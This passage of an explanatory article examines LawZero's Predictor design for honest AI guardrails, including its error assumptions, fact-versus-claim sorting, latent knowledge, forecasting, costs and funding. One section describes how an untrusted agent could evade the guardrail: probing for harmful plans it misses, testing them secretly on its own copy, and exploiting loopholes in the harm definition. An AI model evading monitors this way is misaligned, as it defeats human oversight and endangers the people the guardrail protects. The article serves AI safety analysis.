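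An appendix to the paper studies this problem with a simplified model in which a Predictor's errors fall at random across all the questions it can answer. Suppose there are 10,000 questions and 100 of them are critical to some harm. On average, 1 per cent of the total squared error falls on the critical questions. If at least 5 per cent must fall on them to cause the harm, the chance of that happening in the model is below 10⁻⁸⁹. But according to the appendix, this protection can collapse if errors on the critical questions tend to occur together and training hardly penalises them. If the critical questions typically received 5 per cent of the error instead of 1, there would be no protection.

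Bengio and colleagues expect a shared error to conflict with other things the Predictor has learned. For example, the Predictor would have to judge the same message harmless when worded warmly and harmful when rephrased. Training penalises such inconsistencies, which should make some shared errors rarer, but experiments are needed to find out how much rarer.

### Sorting claims from facts

The design depends on contextualisation, but the 2026 paper specifies what this step must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. A program would have to sort an enormous amount of text, and if it stored a false claim as fact, the Predictor would treat that claim as certain. Bengio and colleagues reduce this danger by treating a statement as someone's claim unless there is strong reason to treat it as fact.

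The paper's examples leave the boundary between facts and claims unclear. "The Earth orbits the Sun" is stored as a fact, yet scientific theories in general are treated as claims. Attackers could also exploit the sorting process. A false article does limited damage because it counts only as evidence that someone wrote it, but the paper does not rule out attacks on the sorting program itself or on a large part of the data.

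In fields such as politics, nearly all the records would be claims, so the Predictor would see few statements marked as fact. It might then fail to learn how "X is true" differs from "people say X" in those fields. The Explainer must therefore always consider "X is true" as a possible explanation. This rule is meant to solve the problem by making the Predictor judge whether a claim is true whenever it explains why someone made it.

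Even so, the meaning of a statement could drift. For example, the Predictor might come to treat "the treaty is being kept" as "inspectors would say that the treaty is being kept". The two agree in almost every past case, but differ when inspectors miss a violation, which is when a government most needs the right answer. Researchers call the general problem of getting a system to report what it has learned, instead of what people would say, eliciting latent knowledge.

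When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this drift in meaning. He argued that it should not happen but could not rule it out, and suggested comparing how the Predictor and an ordinary language model use words. That comparison would catch large errors but might miss the treaty case, because an ordinary model has also learned mainly from what people say.

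Bengio claims only a partial solution. He argues that with enough data and computation, people could trust the Predictor when it was highly confident, though it might still fail to report something it has learned. A guardrail could then block any action unless the Predictor was confident that the action was safe. This would protect people but also block some harmless actions, and it still depends on the Predictor interpreting the question as people do.

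### Forecasts for a world that reacts

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system could make forecasts as if it did not exist or could not affect anything. Like the counterfactual oracle's forecasts, these have the drawback of not predicting what will happen once people act on them. The more people rely on the system, the less the real world resembles the one assumed in its forecasts.

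The 2026 design largely avoids this drawback by asking what would follow from each possible answer. However, Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. Before the first Predictor is in use, no records exist of how people react to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues propose adding training data made up of small artificial cases in which a forecast changes the outcome. These might teach the general idea, but they would reveal little about how a bank's customers or a rival government would respond.

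The design also assumes that the causes of future events have already operated in the past. This is reasonable for physics but less certain for a society that is starting to rely on a new kind of forecaster, although old examples such as published polls and market forecasts would help.

### Misuse, attacks and agents built on the Predictor

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the safety paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. The result covers only the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals.

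People could still misuse an honest Predictor, so Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access. They suggest that a public version might need only two rules: users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask how people or other agents would behave. Asking what an expert chemist would do, for example, could yield a recipe for a drug. Taken literally, the second rule would also stop the public from asking whether a government will keep a treaty. Many of the forecasts that could help reduce existential risk would then be available only to approved users.

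The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which matters a great deal if the Predictor is to guard an untrusted agent. Such an agent might search for a harmful action that the guardrail wrongly passes. If the guardrail misses one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that could try 100,000 different harmful plans would find about ten that get through. The developer could limit attempts and shut the agent down after a few blocked plans, but an agent with its own copy of the guardrail could test plans without the developer knowing.

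The definition of harm can fail in the same way. Designers have to describe the harmful event in words, and an agent may find an action that complies with the wording but still does damage. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition agents could not exploit this way would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

Customers want agents, so LawZero also plans to turn the Predictor into one. Bengio told Wiblin that a program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. He believes modified training can give this agent the same kind of guarantee. The 2026 paper does not include that result, and says that training the Predictor on feedback from an agent's actions would bring back the incentives the design is meant to remove. Such an agent would also favour actions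 whose chances of success the Predictor had overestimated, since those would look best.

### Prototypes, cost and competition

LawZero has published far more theory than evidence. On 25 November 2026 its Research page listed three works: the 2025 proposal, Fornasiere and colleagues' overview, and the experiment on ordinary language models. None includes a test of a trained Predictor. The page leaves out the 2026 safety paper, so LawZero may have results that are not listed there. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the system is under way and that they are testing each component at increasing scale.

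The cheaper way to build a prototype is to train an existing language model further on contextualised data. But the safety argument assumes that training starts from a network with random settings, which has no coherent goals. An existing model may already have learned goals from human text, so the argument would not apply to it. Bengio and colleagues accept this but say that such a prototype could still provide evidence about the method's accuracy and safety. For the full argument to apply, developers would have to train a new model from scratch, which is much more expensive.

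Bengio told Wiblin that his approach could reuse most of the data and techniques behind current models, need not cost more, and might produce a more capable system. The 2026 paper supports part of this, since a system that can judge statements can in principle judge "the next word of this text is 'rain'" and so do what a language model does. The paper does not show that it would do this as well for the same money. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably invest more in the method if it produced better models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing models.

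A Predictor trained on fixed records also cannot choose its own experiments, and doing so is often the quickest way to identify causes. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold or human scientists run the experiments and give the Predictor the results. This would restore much of its ability to learn about causes, but people would have to monitor a scaffold that runs its own experiments as they would any other agent.

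Money is a more immediate problem. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model at the scale of the leading ones costs billions, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. In September the Canadian and German governments provided 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will pay for more researchers and for computing equipment in Canada. It should be enough to run serious experiments but not to match the largest companies.

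Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory, and fear it will arrive too late because the leading models are improving so fast. The worry about timing applies even to the guardrail, the easiest use for AI companies to adopt because they could add it to the agents they already sell. A guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero has to either keep pace with the agents or persuade a company or government to train a large Predictor for it. Bengio plans to demonstrate the method on open-source models first and then seek funding for a larger model, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

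In a useful demonstration, LawZero would train two copies of the same open-source model with the same amount of computation, one on contextualised data and the other in the ordinary way. It would use both as guardrails, and another team would try to get harmful actions past them. The comparison would show whether the method catches more harmful actions and how many harmless ones it blocks, though it could not establish the values of C_bad and R_shell.
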